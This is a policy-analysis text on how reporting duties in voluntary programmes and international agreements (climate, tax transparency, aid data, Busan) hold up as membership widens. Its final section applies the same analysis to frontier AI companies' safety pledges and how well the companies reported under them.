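*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) offers a theory of why voluntary programmes differ. It compares them to clubs, whose members share a benefit, such as a golf course, that outsiders cannot use. In a voluntary programme the shared benefit is the label. One member's use of the label does not reduce what is left for the others, at least while members follow the programme's rules.

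Whether the club works depends on its standards, which set out what members must do, and its "swords", the outside audits, disclosure and sanctions that enforce those standards. Responsible Care in the 1990s had elaborate standards but hardly any swords. The Global Compact has undemanding standards, a disclosure rule and a sanction for members that don't report, but no audit. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that 250,000 sites had adopted by 2010, has roughly the same standards as Responsible Care did but also requires outside audits. Its results are mixed. Among the studies that Berliner and Prakash review, one found that American plants complied better with clean-air law after adopting it, while another found no improvement in British sites' compliance with regulation.

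*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a review of the rules of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring lets companies shirk even where standards are strict.

Potoski and Prakash expect some trade-off between strictness and size, because stricter standards put off companies whose customers wouldn't reward them enough to cover the cost. They also think a larger programme benefits from having a more familiar label, which the label example leaves out. This advantage shrinks as membership grows, because a label that every company has doesn't distinguish any of them. Some programmes deal with this by offering tiers. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, has four levels from Certified to Platinum. Tiers are the corporate version of differentiated obligations, and they let customers see which terms a member accepted. If the ten honest companies in the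 example had their own gold label, the fifteen others could not devalue it.

The theory also suggests why a programme's written terms might weaken even without new members. Because reputations change slowly, a sponsor known for strict standards can quietly relax them and still benefit from its reputation. Companies, however, worry that the sponsor will tighten the terms after they have spent money on joining.

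### Letting companies in first and raising the bar later

Some sponsors deliberately make it easy to join. Georg Kell, who ran the Global Compact in its first years, said in a 2010 interview quoted by Berliner and Prakash that "we have always kept the GC's entry barrier intentionally low". He wanted companies with serious problems to join the conversation, learn from others and improve. A commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *United Nations Global Compact*, adds that a company invites scrutiny when it makes a written commitment. Critics can then quote its promise back at it.

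The Compact's history supports part of this reply. Thousands of companies joined on easy terms, and the Compact then cut the time they could go without reporting from four years to a few months. Its reporting terms became stricter as it grew, which the argument about widening does not predict. Responsible Care also added certification after companies had joined.

There is much less evidence that members' conduct later improves. The best is a 1999 study by Khanna and Damon, cited by Berliner and Prakash, which found that companies in a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme on toxic pollutants cut their emissions more than companies outside it. But the agency was a regulator that already collected emissions figures under federal law, so a company that joined and did nothing could not easily hide its inaction. The Compact's sponsor was not a regulator and did not already collect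 such figures.

Kell's view is harder to defend for Responsible Care, which held the workshops and regular meetings through which weaker companies were supposed to learn. King and Lenox found no significant change in companies' performance after they joined. They also cite a study of 16 plants in which Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme. If that pattern is general, low entry requirements mainly benefit the companies that least need help.

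### Expulsion and the law

The Compact can expel thousands of companies because most of them are small. Removing a bakery or a consultancy from a programme of 20,000 members does not hurt its credibility the way losing China would have at Busan. The largest companies are harder to expel, since a chemical programme would also have lost credibility without DuPont. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits how far an industry association can punish its members.

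Companies, unlike states, are also subject to a government. The emissions law that made King and Lenox's study possible applied to companies whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme, and it covered more than 95% of the chemical industry's output. The nuclear industry shows how a voluntary body can use a government's power. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its own members. It has twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, and in one case the regulator shut the plant down. King and Lenox think the threat of regulatory action may explain why the institute succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

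The Compact itself has backed mandatory due diligence in a statement on European rules (UN Global Compact, 2025). Such due diligence requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their operations and deal with them. But governments can also withdraw legal duties. UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP* notes that the EU has relaxed its climate reporting standard, and that companies it covers no longer have to disclose a plan for cutting their emissions.

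## Agreements that widened without losing their reporting

The newcomers at Busan did not have to report, and the partnership that followed never settled what they should report. Governments faced much the same problem with climate change, tax secrecy and the publication of aid data, and got better results. States that had disclosed little came to disclose more, and most of those already reporting continued to do so.

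Climate is the largest of these cases but an imperfect test, because nearly every country had joined the climate convention by the end of the 1990s and membership hardly grew afterwards. Instead, serious reporting duties spread to more of the existing members, including China, India and Brazil.

### Two classes of reporter

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) separated the members listed in its Annex I, which were the rich industrial countries and much of the former Soviet bloc, from the rest. Annex I countries had to submit a first report on their emissions and policies within six months of joining. They later agreed to file an annual emissions inventory and let expert teams review it.

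Developing countries had three years to submit a first report, or longer if the money for it came late. The treaty set no interval for later reports, and nobody reviewed them. In return for even these light duties, the rich countries promised to pay the full agreed cost of the reporting.

This arrangement produced very little information. China sent its first report in 2004, with emissions figures for 1994, and its second in 2012. By then it had been the world's largest emitter for several years.

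### What China refused at Copenhagen

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to decide what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, which bound only developed countries. China had offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40% to 45% by 2020, and the Obama administration wanted outsiders to be able to check whether it did. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, told the conference that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries only if every major economy was open about what it was doing to limit emissions.

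China replied that foreign inspection would infringe its sovereignty, because its target was voluntary and it was paying for the cuts itself. It would accept outside checks only on projects with foreign funding. On the last night Barack Obama reached a compromise with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries would report every two years and check their own actions. The reports would then go through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Several governments objected to the whole accord, so the conference only took note of it.

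Negotiators spent the next two annual conferences, in Cancún and Durban, working out what the phrase meant. Without that work, it could easily have ended up as empty as the voluntary clause at Busan. The negotiators set December 2014 as the date for the first of the new reports. A team of experts would analyse each one in consultation with the government that wrote it, and other governments could then ask questions in an open session. Neither the experts nor the other governments could discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate.

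### Common rules and self-chosen targets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 put all its members under a single reporting framework. Article 13 requires each member to provide an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its own target. Negotiators agreed on the detailed rules at Katowice in 2018. The table applies the seven questions to what developing countries were required to do at each stage.

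| Question | Convention, 1992 | Cancún and Durban, 2010–11 | Paris, with the 2018 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Every member | Those with the capacity and support | Every member |
| On what? | Emissions and policies | Emissions and policies | Emissions and progress on targets |
| How often? | No interval after the first | Every two years | Every two years |
| To whom? | The secretariat | The secretariat | The secretariat |
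| Is it public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks it? | Nobody | Expert teams | Expert teams |
| What follows from silence? | Nothing | Nothing | A committee opens a case |
| Score | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The least developed countries and small island states still get easier terms. They may report at their own discretion, so their version of the terms loses the points for frequency and for silence. Other developing countries can claim flexibility on particular items if they lack the capacity. For instance, a country can report three greenhouse gases instead of the seven that the full rules require. The country has to say which allowance it is using, explain why, and estimate when it will no longer need it, but reviewers cannot challenge the decision to use it.

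The Paris Agreement, unlike the Busan text, makes reporting legally binding. Under Article 13, members "shall" submit reports and "shall" support developing countries in doing so, as the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) sets out. In practice, this differs less from a voluntary commitment than it sounds, because the committee that deals with missing reports cannot punish anyone.

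Emission targets, unlike reporting requirements, became less binding. Governments negotiated a target for each developed country under Kyoto, but under Paris each country sets its own and has no legal duty to achieve it. The resulting targets are modest. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Geo News, 2026) reports that, according to a UN assessment, current targets are expected to cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels.

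Freedom to set their own targets does not fully explain why developing countries accepted stronger reporting, because China had also chosen its own target in 2009 and still resisted outside checks. That freedom may have helped, since a government that sets its own target has less to fear from disclosing whether it met it, and across environmental treaties generally, specific targets deter countries from joining while monitoring does not. But something else must have changed by 2015. Experts had begun to analyse other developing countries' reports under the milder process agreed at Cancún, which did not let them judge a country's policies. This may have reassured China, although it did not file its own first report until January 2017. China had also started trial carbon markets, which need reliable emissions data regardless of foreign demands.

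Developed countries no longer faced one penalty for inadequate reporting once the rules became common. Kyoto's compliance committee could bar a country from emissions trading if its reporting system was inadequate, and it did this to Greece in 2008. The Paris committee has no such power. This is the best evidence in the climate case that wider duties weaken reporting, since developed countries gave up the penalty under rules that China also had to accept. However, the penalty had never applied to the United States, which did not ratify Kyoto, and it mattered only to governments that wanted to trade emissions.

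### Who has filed

The first transparency reports under the Paris Agreement were due on 31 December 2024. About 90 of the 195 members at the time met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 reports by 27 February 2025. The 90 members that had still not reported were all outside Annex I.

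Late reports have kept arriving. The total was 129 in February 2026, according to Jigme's presentation in *Transparency Outlook* (2026). It had reached 137 by the end of October, when WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) put the share of global emissions they covered at about 85%. The latest count, as of 17 November 2026, is 140. Expert teams had reviewed 112 of these reports, and other governments had questioned 80 members.

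The count of 140 comes from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the overall political statement for that month's climate summit in Antalya. Governments never adopted the statement because it "failed to find consensus", according to the UN's climate chief, Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. The reporting rules stayed in force regardless.

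With 194 members left after the American withdrawal, 140 reports make a rate of about 72%, but that rate combines countries required to report with countries that can choose whether to. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 105 members had met the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not fully done so, a rate of 88% among those required to report. The remaining 75 or so members roughly match the number of least developed countries and small island states in the agreement, which have discretion over reporting. Of these, 27 had reported by early June, or 36%. Low reporting by this group would therefore lower the overall rate substantially even if every other member met its requirements.

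The committee has no sanctions, but in 2025 it opened 208 cases over late reports and late targets, wrote to the governments concerned and offered them consultations. It recorded 13 more mandatory reports between its October 2025 and March 2026 meetings, though nobody can tell how many of them governments would have submitted without the letters.

Some of the reporting also depends on temporary help. Many governments told the UNFCCC that they relied heavily on foreign consultants and a handful of trained officials. Their funding usually comes project by project, and their reports are delayed while they wait for it. A country may therefore file one report and miss the next because its grant has run out. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, and by August only Colombia had submitted one, according to the UNFCCC's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency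 Report* (2026).

### The United States stops reporting

The clearest lapse in reporting in the climate regime is by a long-standing member, the United States, which in 2025 did not file the yearly inventory that the 1992 convention requires. CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency had not skipped publication in nearly 30 years. Russia was the only other Annex I country to miss that inventory, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2026). The United States then left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports, and is due to leave the convention in February 2027.

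The agency gave no reason for holding back the inventory, but the Trump administration was closing climate programmes generally at the time, which is enough to explain the decision without China's conduct. Resentment of developing countries may also have contributed. When Trump announced the first American withdrawal from Paris in 2017, he complained that China could go on raising its emissions for years. But that complaint was about targets, and by 2025 developing countries were reporting more than ever before.

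### Tax havens and the Global Forum

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes admitted some of the most secretive places in the world without lowering its requirements. Its original standard requires members to answer each other's requests for tax information. If the French tax authority suspects a resident of hiding money in the Cayman Islands, it can ask the Cayman authorities who owns a company or what an account contains. They have to find out and answer, even if local law protects bank secrecy. The answers are confidential, so members report to one another and not to the public.

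The Forum grew out of an OECD campaign that in 2000 named 35 tax havens and threatened "defensive measures" against any that would not promise to cooperate. By 2002 all but seven had promised. Several complained, however, that two OECD members, Switzerland and Luxembourg, had declined to support the project, and they made their cooperation conditional on OECD countries meeting the same standard. These newcomers wanted the incumbents to disclose more, whereas a non-reporter trying to make its silence less conspicuous would be expected to want them to disclose less. The newcomers didn't necessarily want transparency, though. A haven that discloses while Switzerland doesn't loses customers to Switzerland, and some may have hoped that the condition would never be met.

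The Bush administration withdrew its support for much of the campaign in 2001, and for several years the promises changed little. The financial crisis followed, along with a leak of client data from a bank in Liechtenstein and an admission by the Swiss bank UBS that it had helped Americans evade tax. In April 2009 G20 leaders threatened sanctions against uncooperative jurisdictions, and the OECD published a new list the same day.

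A jurisdiction could get off the list by signing 12 agreements to exchange information, and it could largely choose its partners. One package deal with the Nordic countries counted as seven because it included Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The count was a poor measure of openness, since a haven could reach 12 without signing with the countries whose residents used its banks.

Later in 2009, members reorganised the Forum and gave it the job of checking whether jurisdictions actually exchanged information. Any jurisdiction could join on equal terms if it committed to the standard, agreed to be reviewed and contributed to the budget, even if it did not yet comply. Reviewers examined first its laws and then its practice, including whether it had answered other countries' requests. Members could adopt a report over the objection of the jurisdiction under review. The Forum also reviewed non-members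 that it considered relevant, so a financial centre could not avoid review by declining to join.

Established members could fail the reviews too. In the first full set of ratings, in 2013, four jurisdictions failed, including two European Union members, Cyprus and Luxembourg (International Tax Review, *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum*). Luxembourg was also a founding member of the OECD. Both countries later changed their rules and received better ratings.

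The standard also became stricter as the Forum grew. From 2016, the reviews also covered whether authorities could identify the real people behind a company. The Forum had about 90 members when it was reorganised and now has 172, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026). In 2025, it trained more than 20,000 officials and gave direct help to over 110 jurisdictions.

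### How much the ratings prove

The OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026) reports that, of the 135 jurisdictions the Forum has fully reviewed since 2016, 91% are "compliant" or "largely compliant", 6% are partially compliant and 3% are non-compliant. The high pass rate could mean that most havens have reformed, or that the reviewers are lenient.

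Some evidence supports the second reading. The Forum rates Tanzania "largely compliant" although the country has had few requests to answer and still has gaps in its records of who owns companies. In 2017, shortly before the G20 was to receive a list of uncooperative jurisdictions, the Forum used a fast procedure to give provisional upgrades to jurisdictions that had promised or begun reforms. Only Trinidad and Tobago ended up on the list.

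The OECD's *Enhanced monitoring report on the implementation of the standard on transparency* (2026) describes how members follow up recommendations after a jurisdiction has been rated. Fifty-three members supplied more than 800 comments on the jurisdictions under monitoring. A country that requested information knows whether it got an answer, so it is hard for a secretive partner to pass off a good law as good practice. A jurisdiction that has made no real progress on a recommendation in more than three years must submit a timetable and report every year. This applied to 17 recommendations across 10 jurisdictions.

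The threat of a blacklist gives the ratings their force. The European Union has kept one since 2017 and uses the Forum's ratings as one of its criteria. A listed jurisdiction can lose access to EU funds, and payments to companies based there can face tax penalties. Some development banks also restrict lending that passes through poorly rated places. An economy that depends on offshore finance can lose far more from these measures than an aid provider could lose by ignoring the partnership set up after Busan.

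Few important financial centres now stay outside the Forum. Taiwan does, for political reasons, and it exchanges information with a few countries under separate agreements. More than 100 jurisdictions have also adopted the Forum's second standard, under which tax authorities send one another account data every year without waiting for a request. The United States has not, and its absence matters more than Taiwan's. It relies instead on a 2010 law that imposes a 30% tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that don't report their American customers. The United States did more than any other government to break Swiss bank secrecy, but it sends back less information than it receives and discloses less than Switzerland does under the second standard.

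### Aid data without a common text

Some donors went ahead without the agreement of reluctant partners. At the Accra meeting in 2008, Britain and a group of other donors launched the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI). They designed a common electronic format in which any organisation could publish how much it was spending, where and on what. The official talks within the Development Assistance Committee continued separately and, as Barder put it, could go only as fast as "the slowest ship in the convoy".

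By Barder's figures, donors accounting for half of global aid were publishing this way by November 2011. He had earlier run a programme that campaigned for open aid data, so he was not a detached observer. He proposed the same method for other reforms. Everybody would sign a text of general principles, and smaller coalitions would move ahead on particular promises and shame the rest into following. Campaigners could then press their own governments to join a coalition, as Engineers Without Borders was doing in Canada.

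Canada and the United States announced at Busan that they would join the initiative, and the Busan agreement's promise on aid data drew on the initiative's format. USAID, the American aid agency, started publishing in 2013, according to Publish What You Fund's *News roundup* (2025). So this part of donors' reporting became stronger at the same meeting that left their other monitoring terms vague. Donors could publish their own figures without newcomers' consent, so no newcomer could block the change.

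Publish What You Fund (2024) counted 1,641 publishers registered with IATI in April 2024, of which 230 updated their data at least quarterly and 900 had added nothing for a year. But the 230 included many of the world's largest aid organisations, and IATI says its data cover nearly two-thirds of official aid. Many of the inactive publishers are probably small charities that registered because a donor made publication a condition of a grant, and stopped publishing when the grant ended. As with nil returns to the arms register, a count of participants is a poor measure of how much information has been lost.

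The initiative has no peer review, but an outside group, Publish What You Fund, has ranked the transparency of about 50 of the largest aid agencies every two years since 2012 in its Aid Transparency Index. Its staff argue, in Devex's *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here's what it means*, that the ranking has persuaded reluctant agencies to start publishing. They were appealing for money at the time, so the claim needs some independent support. The timing of two decisions suggests the claim may be right. In 2024, an index year, the United Arab Emirates published for the first time and Japan resumed after a gap of several years, according to Publish What You Fund's *2024 unwrapped*.

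Depending on an outside ranking is risky because the ranking can lose its funding. *How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* (Ainsworth, 2025) reports that a lack of funds looked likely to prevent the 2026 edition until its publishers found a new business model. The initiative has also done little about the non-reporters who caused the argument at Busan. China does not publish its aid through the initiative, so researchers still have to piece together much of Chinese lending from recipients' records and press reports.

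### What Busan lacked

| Feature | Climate | Tax | Aid data | Busan partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated obligations | Yes, with some duties for every group | Few, mostly in timing | None, since joining is optional | Yes, with no duties for Southern providers |
| Help with reporting | Paid for by richer members | Training and advice | Shared tools and guidance | Little aimed at Southern providers |
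| Cost of staying out | Low | High for a financial centre | A poor ranking for large agencies | None |
| Peer review | Expert review, then questions from governments | Yes, with published ratings | None, but an outside ranking | None of Southern providers |
| Evidence from third parties | Energy statistics, satellites, universities | Countries that sent requests, leaked bank files | Recipients and other donors | Recipients' reports |

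Differentiated obligations cannot explain why some agreements kept their reporting as they widened, because Busan had them too. Gilligan's result shows that incumbents' duties need not fall when members can owe different things, but it does not guarantee that newcomers will owe anything useful. In the climate regime, the lighter terms still include an inventory and a deadline, and a country that uses an allowance must explain why. The lighter terms at Busan had no content, and no one was responsible for adding any.

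Third-party evidence was available after Busan too, but China and India had never agreed to its use. Jurisdictions that join the Global Forum know from the start that their partners will be asked about them. China may object less to scrutiny when it has negotiated the limits in advance. The climate reviews still follow the principles China won at Copenhagen and Cancún, and EnviroNews Nigeria describes them as "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty".

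Members of all three successful agreements received help with reporting, which fits the finding that assistance makes countries more willing to join environmental treaties. Such help would have been less useful at Busan, because China had the means to count its loans but was reluctant to be treated as a donor.

### Design or pressure

Pressure from powerful states seems to have been necessary for reporting to survive, but much of that pressure would have been wasted without well-designed terms. In the tax campaign, the OECD had a model agreement for exchanging information in 2002, but it achieved little until the G20 threatened sanctions seven years later. The threat by itself produced a rush of agreements with Greenland. Members began asking whether requests were being answered only because of the reviews.

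Coercion is a weaker explanation in the climate case. The United States had no blacklist that could frighten China, and most of the $100 billion was never meant for China. Small island states with much to lose from Chinese emissions also demanded openness, so China could not dismiss the demand as a Western one. Recipients of Chinese aid were much more ambivalent about pressing China for openness.

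The American withdrawal partly tests whether climate reporting needs American pressure. Since January 2026 reports and reviews have kept increasing, and in June a record 37 countries presented their reports to other governments, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). But countries had planned and funded much of this work before the United States left, and the European Union and others still press for reporting. The second round of reports will be a better test, particularly if grants shrink.

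None of the features in the table was enough to make the United States report. It stopped filing its climate inventory and stayed out of the automatic exchange of tax data, and nobody blacklisted or penalized it. Third-party evidence limited the damage from the missing climate inventory. On 15 April 2026, the day the government's inventory was due, the University of Maryland published its own. It used the Environmental Protection Agency's recent methods, according to E&E News' *EPA stopped tracking emissions, so this university stepped in*. The university can't do the same for the tax data, because it can't find out what foreigners keep in American bank accounts.

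## Company pledges on frontier AI safety and who reports under them

Since 2023 the developers of the most advanced AI systems have made several public safety pledges. Seven American companies made the first to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the next year. Companies from a wider range of countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An AI summit in New Delhi produced another set of company commitments, and some months later, on 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. That December several of the six backed the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace.

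Both later pledges in the table have weaker reporting terms than the Seoul pledge. If admitting non-reporters weakens reporting terms, Seoul's should be the weakest of these.

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 16 | 20 | 6 | Accounts differ |
| Who reports? | Each company | Each company | No duty to report outside the company | No duty to report |
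| On what? | Each model's abilities, limits and safety tests | Risk thresholds and planned responses | Nothing | Nothing |
| How often? | With each significant new model | Once, by early 2025 | No interval | No interval |
| To whom? | The public | The public | The company's own board | Nobody |
| Is it public? | Yes | Yes | No such duty | No such duty |
| Who checks it? | Nobody | Nobody | An outside auditor | Nobody |
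| What follows from silence? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Score | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first column makes the 2023 pledge look stronger than it is, because it describes only one of the eight commitments. The other seven had no reporting clause and score 0. The Seoul pledge gets no point for frequency because it set companies only one deadline. The accord scores so low because its reports go only to a company's own board, which does not count as reporting.

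### From seven companies to sixteen

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the original commitments. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the numbers needed to copy a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House's *Fact Sheet Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments* (2023) lists eight more companies that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

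The text covered more models after the second group signed, contrary to what the argument about widening predicts. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company whose models lagged behind GPT-4 could have signed it and had no obligations for years. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which brought the newcomers' next models into scope. If it also applied to the first seven companies, it covered any new model of theirs that was more powerful than their previous best, even if competitors had more powerful ones.

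No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, treat this as the pledge's main design flaw and tried to check for themselves. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an extract from the text. For the extract about "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company got the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

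OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with four, or 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A zero means that they found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so without telling anyone. That is quite likely for model weights, since publishing details of security measures can help attackers. The scores are therefore a good measure of what outsiders can see, but not of how many promises the companies broke. The paper gives the average score for securing model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the difference depends on whether Palantir gets zero or full marks.

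### Were the late signers less open?

The first seven companies averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Adding the nine later companies lowered the overall average by about 16 points, entirely because their scores were lower. Wang and colleagues scored all the companies on a single date, so their study can't show whether any early signer disclosed less after the others joined.

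They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Several of the September companies mainly sell software or services built around AI, and it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly trains models how it protects model weights. A shortage of time is a weaker explanation, because every company except Apple, which had five months, had more than 15 months before the scoring.

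But a poor fit can also raise a score. Companies that made no sound or image models got full marks for labelling the output of such models, because they had nothing to label. The table averages the scores again without these two ill-fitting commitments, using the study's score for each company on each commitment and the higher of the two scores for Palantir.

| Average score | Joined July 2023 | Joined September 2023 | Apple |
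|---|---|---|---|
| All eight commitments | 69% | 45% | 13% |
| Without labelling and model weights | 68% | 40% | 17% |
| Publishing reports on models | 76% | 61% | 14% |
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% | 0% |

Excluding the two commitments widens the gap between the groups from 24 points to 28, so these two do not explain the late signers' lower scores.

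The third row is the best test of openness, because it covers the only commitment that required companies to publish anything. Its gap is 15 points, much smaller than the overall gap, and IBM and Nvidia both did better than OpenAI. This suggests that the late signers were not especially secretive. However, while all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, only five published safety evaluations, all of them among the first seven signers.

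The gap is widest in the last row, which covers what Wang and colleagues call third-party reporting, meaning reports made to the company by outsiders. Companies promised to offer bounties or prizes to people who found weaknesses in their AI systems, and to extend their existing bounty schemes to AI. The average score was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Of the September group, only Adobe earned a point. Companies can't easily cite secrecy as a reason for not disclosing a bounty, since a bounty works only if people know about it. Some of the failures may be less serious than they look, though. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty scheme but got no point because it had not said that the scheme covered its AI systems.

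The date of signing may not matter much in itself. Six of the first seven companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on how to carry out such commitments, and none of the later signers did. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. A single company is weak evidence, but its score is what one would expect if large, well-staffed developers find it easier to document what they do.

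A poor fit between the promises and the company's business is a reasonable explanation for Palantir, but not for Cohere and Stability AI, which scored 43% and 37%, because developing models is their main business. Both are much smaller than Google, and a lack of resources is at least as plausible an explanation for their scores as a wish to hide something. The scores can therefore be explained without adverse selection.

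### Seoul: strong terms that several signers ignored

Sixteen companies initially agreed to the Seoul commitments, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, at what threshold it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. A company that could not do this would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

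This went further than the 2023 pledge, under which no company had promised to stop building anything. The first of these pledges to include a Chinese company was therefore also the most demanding. The negotiators may have softened an earlier draft to include that company, but the reporting terms lost only the point for frequency compared with the text that American companies had signed ten months before.

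METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks the frameworks. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts 20 companies that had agreed to the commitments, but only 12 published frameworks. Four of the 20 companies, Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined after the original 16.

| | Published a framework | Had not | Rate |
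|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 companies | 10 | 6 | 63% |
| Four newcomers | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The newcomers lowered the reporting rate by less than three percentage points, and most of the companies that didn't report had signed on the first day. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers without a framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some may have published one since. METR treats the other two non-reporters, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as having reported would raise the original group's rate to 75%.

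These companies did not refuse strong reporting terms, as the argument about widening assumes non-reporters will. They accepted them and then published nothing.

All three Chinese signers were among the six that published no framework, but so were companies from France, the United States and the Emirates. G42, another Emirati company, did publish one. Inflection is a special case because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, leaving it with little frontier development for a framework to cover.

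Some of the published frameworks left out things the companies had agreed to in Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Cohere's framework deals mainly with harms such as malware and insecure code, which are closer to its business customers' concerns than biological weapons are. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting a model's release and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six companies had thresholds and both kinds of condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Even a published threshold may not bind a company very strictly. xAI's framework, for example, describes metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize".

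A more basic limitation is that a framework is mostly a plan, not a report. A company can publish an excellent plan and never say whether it followed it, so Seoul's score of 4 is probably generous.

A California law, SB 53, has since made it harder to judge what the Seoul pledge achieves. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If Google or OpenAI keeps its framework online now, that is little evidence that the pledge is effective. The law gives less reason to expect a framework from a smaller developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi.

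### A pledge of their own

In December 2024 an industry alliance in China announced separate safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, protect data, and be more open about their safety measures. Unlike the Seoul signers, they did not promise to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, or to stop development if they could not keep risks below them.

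Having two texts resembles Gilligan's differentiated obligations. Most of the 17 companies owe lighter duties under the Chinese text, and nobody had to rewrite the Seoul commitments to suit them. However, this happened by accident, since the Chinese text appeared seven months after Seoul. It also has the same weakness as the Busan arrangement. A duty to be more open, with no date or required contents, gives outsiders very little to hold a company to.

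### The incumbents' retreat

The clearest weakening since Seoul has been in the promises of the most open companies. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an index in which seven outside reviewers grade nine companies' safety practices on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in the July 2026 edition Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

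All four companies, counting DeepMind as part of Google, were among the first seven signers in 2023 and had the full set of Seoul elements in their frameworks in December 2025. The institute has long wanted drastic action on AI, and several reviewers share its worries, so the grades may be harsher than another panel's would be. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their model weights. But whether a company has removed a sentence about pausing from its own policy is less a matter of opinion than its grade.

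Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and until 2026 it included a promise to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

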